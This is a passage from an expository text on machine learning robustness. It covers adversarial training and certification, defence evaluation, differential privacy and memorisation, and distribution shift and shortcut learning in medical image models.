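Suppose a value starts at 100 out of 255 and the random change makes it 103. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the next moves take it to 105, 107 and 109, and step 4 reduces it to 108. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with this ten-move search takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. They also used a loss that balances performance on altered and unaltered images.

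Madry's group reported that their adversarially trained digit classifier was about 89% accurate under the strongest attack they tried, which could change each pixel's value by up to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, with the 8/255 limit, accuracy was about 46%. An ordinarily trained network gets almost nothing right under such attacks. However, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images and can make it easier to identify which records were used in training.

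### Certified robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model gets right under the worst permitted change. An attack can only give an upper bound on it, because a harmful change may exist even if the attack doesn't find one. Certificates give a lower bound by proving that no change within a given distance can alter the model's answer.

Randomised smoothing gives such proofs for large networks. In place of the network's answer on the image itself, the smoothed classifier outputs the answer that the network gives most often when someone adds normally distributed noise to the image. Suppose this noise has standard deviation σ in every value and the network outputs "harmless" with probability *p*, which is greater than one half. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed answer stays "harmless" for every change whose Euclidean length is less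 than

σΦ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *p*. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the network's two answers meet at a flat boundary, at a distance *r* from the image. A noisy copy of the image falls on the "harmless" side with probability Φ(*r*/σ). If this equals *p*, then *r* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*), and an attacker has to move the image that far before "harmless" loses its majority. The main part of the proof shows that no other shape of boundary with the same *p* lets an attacker flip the smoothed answer with a shorter move.

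Nobody knows *p* exactly, so engineers run the network on many noisy copies of the image and use a cautious estimate. If the network labels all of 100 copies "harmless", they can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.933, which certifies a radius of 0.75 when σ is 0.5. With 10,000 copies, all labelled "harmless", the radius rises to about 1.6, so certifying a large radius is slow. More noise gives a larger radius for the same *p*, but it makes the image harder to recognise, which tends to lower *p*.

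The radius applies to the whole image, not to each pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a change of 8/255 in all of them has a length of about 1.74. A radius of 0.64 covers a uniform change of slightly less than 3/255. A certificate also does not show whether the original answer was right.

### Why published defences looked stronger than they were

Most defences come without certificates, and their inventors have tended to overrate them. One common reason is gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classification. A very small change to a pixel usually does not change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and a simple gradient-based attack fails. But larger changes within the allowed limit can push many pixels over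 a rounding threshold and change the label.

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven depended on obscuring the gradient. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, using attacks designed for each defence. When a defence included a step such as rounding, they ran it as usual but computed the gradient as if that step were a smooth function. When a defence changed the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Madry's adversarial training withstood the re-examination.

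Designing an attack for every defence takes skill and time, so Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two follow gradients with different loss functions, a third searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth uses no gradients, which makes it useful against gradient masking. A model is counted as robust on an image only if it withstands all four. Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of such testing, reports that many of the published robustness figures were more than 10 percentage points too high. It also notes that even a popular form of adversarial training can suffer from gradient masking under some settings.

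AutoAttack is now the standard test, but passing it does not prove robustness. A defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" did well against it in 2024. When attacks altered a blank image until the model classified it as a cat, the result had recognisable cat-like features, which researchers had previously seen with robust models. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a stronger attack, adapted to this defence, and concludes that the defence is not highly robust. A fixed set of attacks does not adapt to the defence being tested, so a good result against it has the same limitation as the success of Dalvi's filter against a spammer who had not yet reacted to it. Most published defences for language models have fared no better once attackers adapted to them.

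### Current results and the distance to human performance

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the leaderboard's results for 186 adversarially trained models. With the 8/255 limit, the best robust accuracy is 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 44.78% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. On ImageNet it is 62.12%, with a limit of 4/255. The newest of these models dates from 2024, so the figures may miss later progress that nobody submitted. Security specialists dispute how often real attackers would restrict themselves to such small changes.

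Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power would close the remaining gap on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the form

*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and *A*, *B*, *E*, α and β are constants estimated from the results. (They let *B* and *E* depend on the quality of the artificial images.) As *N* and *D* grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches *E*. The formula helped them to find better settings, and their best model reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, about 3 points above the previous record.

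The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited training images of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues also put human performance at about 90%, and estimate that reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Their best model needed somewhat more than 10²¹ operations. The extrapolation is fragile because it covers such a wide range and rests on a single family of networks. Even so, it makes closing the gap by scale alone unlikely with the methods of 2024, and they call for better algorithms and architectures.

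The human figure comes from a small study in which three members of the research team tried to label altered versions of 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that the best model had misclassified under AutoAttack. Their accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on these than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. Some of the attacks had evidently changed what the picture showed. The researchers classed 727 of the images as invalid, and in 39% of those the network and most of the people gave the altered picture the same wrong label. A model that correctly reports what such a picture now shows is still marked wrong on the benchmark.

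Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 percentage points, so these images don't explain why the model falls short of people. The comparison also favours people, because AutoAttack searches for changes that fool the network. A similar search against human viewers might lower their score too.

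## Robustness as protection of the training data

Unlike someone who alters a photograph or poisons a dataset, the outsider in the patient's complaint wasn't trying to make the model make mistakes. The program may even have labelled the patient's mole correctly while revealing that she was in its training data.

Privacy can be treated as a kind of robustness because limiting the influence of any single record helps with both. A robust estimate should not change much when one record changes, and a private one should not reveal whether a particular record was in the data. *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (Dwork and Lei, 2009) was the first paper to make this link explicit, and it showed that robust estimators such as the median and the trimmed mean are good starting points for private ones.

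### Why a stable estimate can still reveal a record

Suppose five people report the values 9, 9, 10, 11 and 11, and a statistician publishes the median, 10. If the third person had reported 11 instead, the median would have moved by only one unit. But anyone who knows the other four values can work out the third person's value from the published median, because any value between 9 and 11 that the third person reports is itself the median.

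Robust statistics limits how far an estimate moves. Privacy requires a limit on how much the probability of each possible output changes, and a procedure with no randomness in it can meet such a limit only by ignoring the data. Differential privacy states the requirement exactly. A randomised procedure *K* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record and every set *S* of possible outputs,

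Pr[*K*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε Pr[*K*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The probabilities come only from the procedure's own random choices, and the data are fixed. ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means more privacy. δ is a small allowance for outputs that exceed the factor e^ε, and analysts usually set it well below 1/n, where n is the number of records. Dwork and Lei compare datasets that differ by replacing one record, while other researchers add or remove one. When δ = 0, ε for replacement is at most twice ε for removal, the same factor as in uniform stability.

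Randomised response, an old technique for surveys on embarrassing subjects, is the simplest example. The clinic asks its patients whether they use sunbeds. Each patient tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A sunbed user therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4, and anyone else with probability 1/4. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, as do those for "no", so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ = 0. If the clinic thought beforehand that a patient had a 10% chance of being a user, her "yes" raises that only to 25%.

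The clinic can still learn about its patients as a group. If a share *p* of them use sunbeds, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + *p*/2, so 400 "yes" answers from 1,000 patients suggest that *p* is about 30%. The coins add a standard error of about 3 percentage points to this estimate, which the clinic would have avoided if everyone had told the truth.

For a numerical result, the analyst can add random noise in proportion to the result's sensitivity, which is the most that one record could change it in any dataset. The median has high sensitivity. For example, the values 0, 0, 0, 1,000 and 1,000 have a median of 0, but changing one of the zeros to 1,000 raises the median to 1,000. A privacy guarantee has to hold for every dataset, including samples like this one that statisticians can disregard because their theorems assume data from something close to a well-behaved distribution.

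Dwork and Lei therefore had their procedure test the data first. It proposes a limit on how far one record could move the median, and counts how many records would have to change before the median left a narrow interval. It adds noise to this count, because even the count could reveal information about the data. If the noisy count is low, the procedure publishes nothing. Otherwise it publishes the median with noise matched to the proposed limit. The parameter δ accounts for the small chance that the noise makes a fragile dataset look safe. On well-behaved data, the median's robustness ensures that the procedure almost always gives an accurate answer. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) later gave a general way to convert robust methods into private ones.

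### What leaks from a trained model

A model trained on people's records can reveal information about those records in several ways. Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Reza Shokri and colleagues began this line of research in 2017. They trained imitation models on data similar to the target's. Because they knew which records each imitation was trained on, they could learn how a model's outputs on those records differ from its outputs on new ones. An imitation of the clinic's program might typically give the right label a probability of 0.99 on photographs it had trained on and 0.85 on comparable new ones. If the clinic's program then gave 0.99 for the patient's photograph, that would be evidence that she had attended the clinic.

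Differential privacy limits every attack of this kind, including those that nobody has invented yet. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the guarantee as a game. The attacker knows two datasets that differ in one record, sees what the procedure produced from one of them, and guesses which it was. With a negligible δ, the share of members he correctly identifies can be at most e^ε times the share of non-members he mistakes for members. If he accepts mistaking 1% of non-members for members, he can identify at most 7.4% of members at ε = 2. At ε = 8, a related bound on his errors still allows him to identify up to 99.97%. Real attackers usually do far worse than the bound, but at ε = 8 the proof alone gives the patient very little protection.

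Language models can leak whole passages of their training data. A model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it is given the opening of a training document, it sometimes continues with the original wording, which may include somebody's name and address. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, note that this also happens to users who are not trying to extract anything.

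### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

The standard way to train a neural network privately is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient of their average loss, and moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, modified this procedure as follows:

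1. Form a batch by including each training example independently with a small probability *q*.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients. Any gradient longer than a limit *C* shrinks to length *C* and keeps its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and move the parameters.
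6. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

With *C* = 5, for example, a gradient of (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (3, 4). Clipping limits the influence of any one example, as Huber's estimator does for an observation. Removing the patient's photograph therefore changes the sum by at most *C*, and this bound is needed to determine how much noise is enough. If σ = 4, the maximum change is a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, so a single step reveals little about her.

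Training takes thousands of steps, and the privacy loss from each step adds to the total. Much of Abadi and colleagues' contribution was a tighter bound on that total. For the same training run, with σ = 4, *q* = 1% and δ = 0.00001, the best earlier theorem gave ε = 9.34 after 10,000 steps, and their method gave 1.26.

Anything that people later compute from the trained parameters has the same protection, so the clinic could publish the model itself. Abadi and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the parameters, knows the training method and may control all the other training records. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) objects that this is the wrong attacker to assume for most language models, because companies usually expose only a model's outputs. In those cases, the noise protects against more than it needs to. The objection does not apply when a developer releases the parameters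 publicly.

One alternative protects the outputs directly. Nicolas Papernot, then at Google Brain, described it at a workshop summarised in the US National Academies' *Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*. The training data is split into separate parts, and one model is trained on each. The models vote on every new case, and the system adds noise to the vote count before it gives the winning label. The patient's photograph is in only one part, so it can change only one vote, which cannot alter the result if 48 of 50 models agree.

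DP-SGD also has proven limits. In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) proved that, for one pass through shuffled data in *M* batches, either σ is at least 1/√(2 ln *M*) or some attacker can tell the two datasets apart fairly well. For *M* = 10,000, the threshold for σ is 0.23. Below it, some attacker has rates of false accusations and missed members that are both at most about 27%, compared with 50% for guessing. In their experiments, noise at the threshold already reduced accuracy substantially. They attribute the limit to the privacy definition, which assumes an attacker who sees every noisy update, rather than to the algorithm.

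A proof covers only the procedure it describes. Dividing by a fixed number in step 5 is harmless, but Wang and colleagues point out that common software divides by a number that depends on the size of the dataset or batch, which changes when one person leaves. The change rescales the noise very slightly in every coordinate, and an attacker with enough coordinates can detect it. They tested four published methods, three of which use a software library from Meta, and found more leakage than the stated guarantee allows. They could run such exacting tests only on small datasets, so the size of the problem in large models is still uncertain.

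### The cost in accuracy

In 2016, Abadi and colleagues' private classifier for handwritten digits was 90% accurate at ε = 0.5 and 97% at ε = 8, compared with 98.3% without privacy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 67% at ε = 2 and 73% at ε = 8, compared with about 80% for the same network without privacy. These CIFAR-10 networks benefited from early layers trained on CIFAR-100, which the researchers treated as public.

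Later results are better, but so are the non-private models they are compared with. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) quotes the best DP-SGD figures for CIFAR-10 from a 2022 paper by Soham De and colleagues, who used no public data. Accuracy was 56.4% at ε = 1 and 81.4% at ε = 8, while the same kind of network exceeds 95% without privacy. At ε = 8, the gap had therefore grown from about 7 points to about 14. (The 2026 paper's own method scores 83% at ε = 1, but its guarantee is weaker than that of DP-SGD.) On ImageNet, which is harder still, the best reported accuracy at ε = 8 was 39.2%, according to *DP-MicroAdam* (2025).

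Pretraining on public data closes much of the gap. *DP-MicroAdam* also reports 83.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8 for a network first trained on ImageNet without privacy. Such pretraining may not help much with medical images. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, observe that the "public" images in these experiments often resemble the private ones, whereas medical images may have few public counterparts. They propose chest X-rays and photographs of the retina as fairer tests.

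Google's VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, shows the cost for text. Google's technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes it as the largest openly released language model trained privately from the start, with ε at most 2 and δ at most about 10⁻¹⁰. Its scores, in per cent, compare with those of two models trained without privacy as follows:

| Model | School science (ARC-E) | Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
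|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B (2019) | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Google says private training now produces a model about as useful as a non-private one from roughly five years earlier. That is fair for the science questions but generous for HellaSwag, where GPT-2 scores almost 9 points higher. Privacy explains only part of the gap to Gemma 3, which also had a newer design and training recipe.

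The VaultGemma team tested for memorised text by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and comparing its continuation with the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if the two matched exactly or differed by no more than 10%. Every earlier Gemma model had memorised some passages, but the team detected none in VaultGemma.

The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than individual people. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, explains that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally supply one that many sequences contain. It may therefore reveal a home address that appears on thirty web pages. The training mixture also included some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For a text that occurs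 in three sequences, the factor e^ε grows from 7.4 to about 400.

Private models tend to make up facts they failed to learn rather than leave them out. Ramesh and colleagues took GPT-J, an older six-billion-parameter model, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data ended. They asked it to write articles on the same topics, and a program checked each claim against the real article. For topics in artificial intelligence, the real articles supported 37.7% of its claims after ordinary training, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The original model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9%. For science topics, privacy lowered the figure by only about 2.5 points. The program's judgements often differed from those of human raters, but the raters also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. A private model needed several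 exposures to a fact before it learned it.

### Feldman's argument for memorising rare cases

Some of this cost may be unavoidable. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that an accurate model sometimes has to memorise individual records, and gave memorisation a precise meaning. For a training algorithm *A*, a dataset *S* and its example *i*, the memorisation of the label *y*ᵢ is

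Pr[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ when *A* trains *h* on *S*] − Pr[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ when *A* trains *h* on *S* without example *i*].

If the clinic's program labels a photograph correctly 95% of the time when the photograph was in its training data and 30% of the time when it was not, the value is 0.65. The average of this value over examples and datasets equals the expected generalisation gap, much as in Bousquet and Elisseeff's identity.

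Feldman's argument concerns data with a long tail, in which some kinds of case are individually rare but numerous in total. Suppose that exactly one of the 1,000 photographs shows a mole on the sole of a foot, and that such moles look unlike any others. If one new patient in a thousand has such a mole, a program that memorises that photograph's label will do better on those patients. The photograph might instead be an oddity that will never recur, in which case memorising it gains nothing. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two possibilities, so an algorithm that doesn't memorise oddities will also miss rare kinds of case that do recur.

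In his model, an algorithm's expected error is at least the best achievable error plus a fixed penalty for every training example that is the only one of its kind and that the algorithm gets wrong. The penalty depends on how common the different kinds are. He calculated it for 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and each one the algorithm gets wrong adds about 0.47/50,000 to its error. An algorithm that guesses among ten labels for these examples gets nine tenths of them wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to the best achievable error of about 15%.

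Differential privacy rules out this kind of memorising. If the program has a 0.1 probability of labelling the photograph of the foot correctly without training on it, training on it at ε = 1 can raise that probability to at most 0.27 (ignoring δ). Feldman concluded that differential privacy reduces accuracy most for the groups with the fewest examples. In the clinic these would be patients with unusual moles, who may also be the easiest to identify.

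In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory by training 2,000 networks on random 70% samples of ImageNet and comparing the networks trained on a given image with those that were not. About 32% of the images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The memorised images were evidently useful, though many were mislabelled or odd. Stronger evidence came from 1,298 test images, about 2.6% of the test set, on which the networks' success depended heavily on a single training image that usually looked like the test image.

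This is good evidence that networks trained in the ordinary way benefit from memorising. It does not show how much memorising is generally needed for accuracy, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far the theorems apply to more typical datasets. The answer depends heavily on Feldman's premise that the algorithm cannot predict a rare case until it has seen one. A network that has already learned from public images what moles on feet look like would have less need to memorise the clinic's only example.

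### Whether a leak is a failure of robustness

A critic may accept the mathematics and still object to calling the protection of training data "robustness". The clinic's program could label every mole correctly, on any camera and under any attack, and still reveal who its patients were. The critic would call this a failure of confidentiality, not robustness. Papernot's list of threats at the National Academies workshop fits this view, since it separates attacks on the confidentiality of training data from attacks that make a model err. Some definitions of robustness also leave out privacy.

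A lock protects the filing cabinet without changing the files, but no lock can fix the clinic's program, because it leaks information through the answers the clinic means to give. The fault is in what the program learned, since its behaviour depends too much on whether one person was in the data. Statisticians have called this kind of dependence a lack of robustness since the 1960s. Limiting it also affects performance. Abadi and colleagues found that their private models were about as accurate on test examples as on training examples, as theory predicts when no single record matters much.

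This reply justifies calling privacy a kind of stability, but a leak is still not a wrong answer. The program that labels every photograph "harmless" is also perfectly private (ε = 0), yet it misses every suspicious mole. Anyone who uses "robust" only for systems that keep performing well therefore has a reason to classify privacy separately. Papernot named the relationship between private learning, robust learning and generalisation as a subject for further research.

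## Robustness as generalisation to changed conditions

The second clinic's errors came from a different camera, with no attacker involved. People who deploy models regard this as the ordinary way for a model to fail, because new hospitals, cameras, seasons and groups of patients will turn up whether or not anyone attacks it. They call a model robust if it keeps working under distribution shift, which is any difference between the source of its training data and the source of the data it is used on.

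Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, call a deployed model robust if its performance does not fall below a permitted level under a specified range of changes to its inputs. They treat good performance on ordinary data as a precondition. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, hold that only consistency matters, so a model that does equally badly on training and test data still counts as robust. Such a model would be no use to a hospital, but the disagreement affects how researchers score models, because a model that scores poorly to begin with can lose few points under a shift.

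### Three ways for the data to change

P(*x*) is how often each input occurs, P(*y*) is how often each answer is correct, and P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of an answer given the input. In covariate shift, P(*x*) changes but P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. The second clinic's photographs are redder, but the correct diagnosis for any given photograph is the same.

In label shift, P(*y*) changes while P(*x* | *y*), the appearance of each condition, stays the same. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, had chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of which showed pneumonia, and from a network of hospitals in Indiana, where the figure was 1.0%. Suppose that pneumonia looks the same in both places, and that a model rightly gives a certain New York X-ray a 60% probability of pneumonia. By Bayes'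 rule, the odds for an identical X-ray from Indiana are

(0.6/0.4) × (0.010/0.990) / (0.342/0.658) ≈ 0.029,

which is a probability of about 3%. A model that still outputs 60% there will raise a great many false alarms.

The relation between input and answer, P(*y* | *x*), can also change, which is called concept shift. Zech and colleagues labelled their New York X-rays using software that read radiologists' reports and marked an X-ray as positive even if the report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The labels from elsewhere were stricter, so the same X-ray could count as positive in New York and negative in Indiana.

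Each kind of shift needs a different remedy. For label shift, engineers can correct the predictions using only the new base rate, as in the calculation above. For covariate shift, they can give more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs, if there are any. If the relation between inputs and labels has changed, they need new labels. Real shifts rarely involve only one kind, and the New York and Indiana X-rays differed in all three ways.

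### Shortcut learning

Suppose that doctors at the first clinic lay a ruler beside any mole that worries them. A program that detects rulers will do well on both the training photographs and the held-back ones, because rulers appear in both, but it will fail at a clinic where nobody uses them. Researchers call this shortcut learning, a term that Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised in 2020. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists the patient's position and text on the image as typical shortcuts in chest X-rays.

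The doctor's check for overfitting would not reveal such a shortcut, because it compares photographs from a single source. (Some AI safety researchers worry about a related failure, in which a system carries a wrongly learned goal into new conditions.)

### Pneumonia and COVID-19 across hospitals

Zech and colleagues trained and tested neural networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A model trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays together reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

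Much of the 0.931 AUC seems to have come from recognising the hospital. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections were from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia were from the NIH. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient therefore has an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Within a single hospital, where the rule is useless, the pneumonia model's AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

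To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
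| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the model performed on data from the hospitals where it was trained and the worse it performed on data from Indiana. This is unusually direct evidence of a shortcut, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. Models trained at a single hospital showed no significant drop in Indiana. The model trained on both hospitals had the largest drop but still had the highest AUC in Indiana (0.815, compared with 0.756 for the Mount Sinai model and 0.725 for the NIH model), so a large drop does not by itself make a model the worse choice.

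Shortcuts are even easier to learn when X-rays of sick and healthy people come from separate sources, as was common in early research on COVID-19. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical detector of that period using 408 positive X-rays from an online collection, drawn largely from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the disease. The model's AUC was 0.992 on held-back X-rays from these collections but 0.76 on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, so it lost about half of its advantage over guessing. A model trained on the Spanish X-rays, where both positive and negative cases came from one region, fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on the first two collections.

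The researchers then swapped the left-or-right markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, and the model's estimate that the healthy patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised it more. They also considered whether the model's complexity explained the drop, but simpler models did no better on outside data. Concept shift was another possible explanation, because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some infected patients have clear lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

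Testing at a second hospital does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in data from either source. If men are more often infected in both places, a model that relies on sex will look good in both.

Better data seems to help more than a better network. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek said that the choice of architecture had a limited effect, while improving the data had a sizeable one. He and DeGrave advise every hospital in a study to contribute both positive and negative cases. Developers can also check a dataset for shortcuts before they use it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each look for one kind of shortcut, so they can find only the kinds that somebody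 has thought of. The programs showed that the diagnosis could be predicted from image sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

If developers know the shortcut, they can train the model to ignore it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) applied this to whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, and the resulting model did better at outside hospitals than ordinary training. (The adversary in the title is a second network that takes part in the training, not an attacker.)

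### Eye screening in Thailand

A shift can make a system less useful even when it doesn't cause wrong predictions. In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues at Google reported on nurses in 11 Thai clinics using a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The system had matched specialists in earlier tests. It rejected photographs too poor to judge, a sensible precaution against shift. But few of the clinics had a room they could darken, so many pictures came out dim or blurred, and the system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images from the first six months. Those patients had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when a nurse could see no sign of disease. Slow internet connections added delays.

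The study observed how people worked with the system and did not measure its accuracy under the new conditions. It matters for robustness because accuracy measured only on accepted images would have left out a fifth of the images, the ones most affected by the shift.

### Benchmarks for changed images

Hospital studies are slow and hard to repeat, so most research on shift uses public collections of altered or newly gathered images. ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet's test photographs at five levels of severity. For each kind of corruption *c*, it compares a model's error rates *E* with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

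CE = Σ *E*(*c*, *s*) / Σ *E*_AlexNet(*c*, *s*),

where both sums run over the severities *s*. The final score averages this over the corruptions, so it is an average-case measure, unlike robust accuracy. A second version first subtracts each model's error on clean images. Suppose that AlexNet errs on 45% of clean images and 75% of blurred ones, and a newer network on 10% and 40%. The newer network's score is 40/75, or 53%, which looks like great progress. But both networks lost 30 points to the blur, so the second version gives 100%, meaning no progress at all. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that real networks had hardly improved on this second measure since AlexNet.

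In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet from new, unaltered photographs, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The latest models lost the least, although they came after the most tuning and should have lost the most if developers' tuning to the old tests had caused the drop. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test brought more than one point on the new one, and the models' ranking barely changed.

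Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder for the models. Crowd workers had judged whether each image matched its label. When the researchers chose only images that nearly all the workers accepted, accuracy on the new ImageNet test rose to about 2 points above the original. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop to noise in these judgements. With only a few workers per image, some doubtful pictures got high scores by luck, so the new test set contained more of them than intended. Correcting for this left about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points unexplained. This supports attributing the drop to a shift in the data, although much of that shift was an accident of measurement.

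### Effective robustness

If accuracy on the old test predicts accuracy on the new one so well, a model that does better on the new test may simply be a better model. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests, but they would call the first more robust. They defined the effective robustness of a model *f* as

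ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy under the shift, and β gives the shifted accuracy that one would expect from a model with that standard accuracy. They estimated β by fitting a straight line to the results of 78 ordinary models, after converting the accuracies to log-odds.

One of the best models in their collection, EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), was trained on an extra 300 million images owned by Google. A model with the same standard accuracy would normally lose 8.6 points on Recht's new ImageNet test. It lost 7.5 points, about seven eighths of the expected drop, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points.

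Effective robustness can also be misleading, because a change in training may raise it while making the model less accurate on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much an intervention changes the model's accuracy on the shifted test. Adversarial training, for instance, often raised effective robustness but lowered relative robustness on neighbouring video frames.

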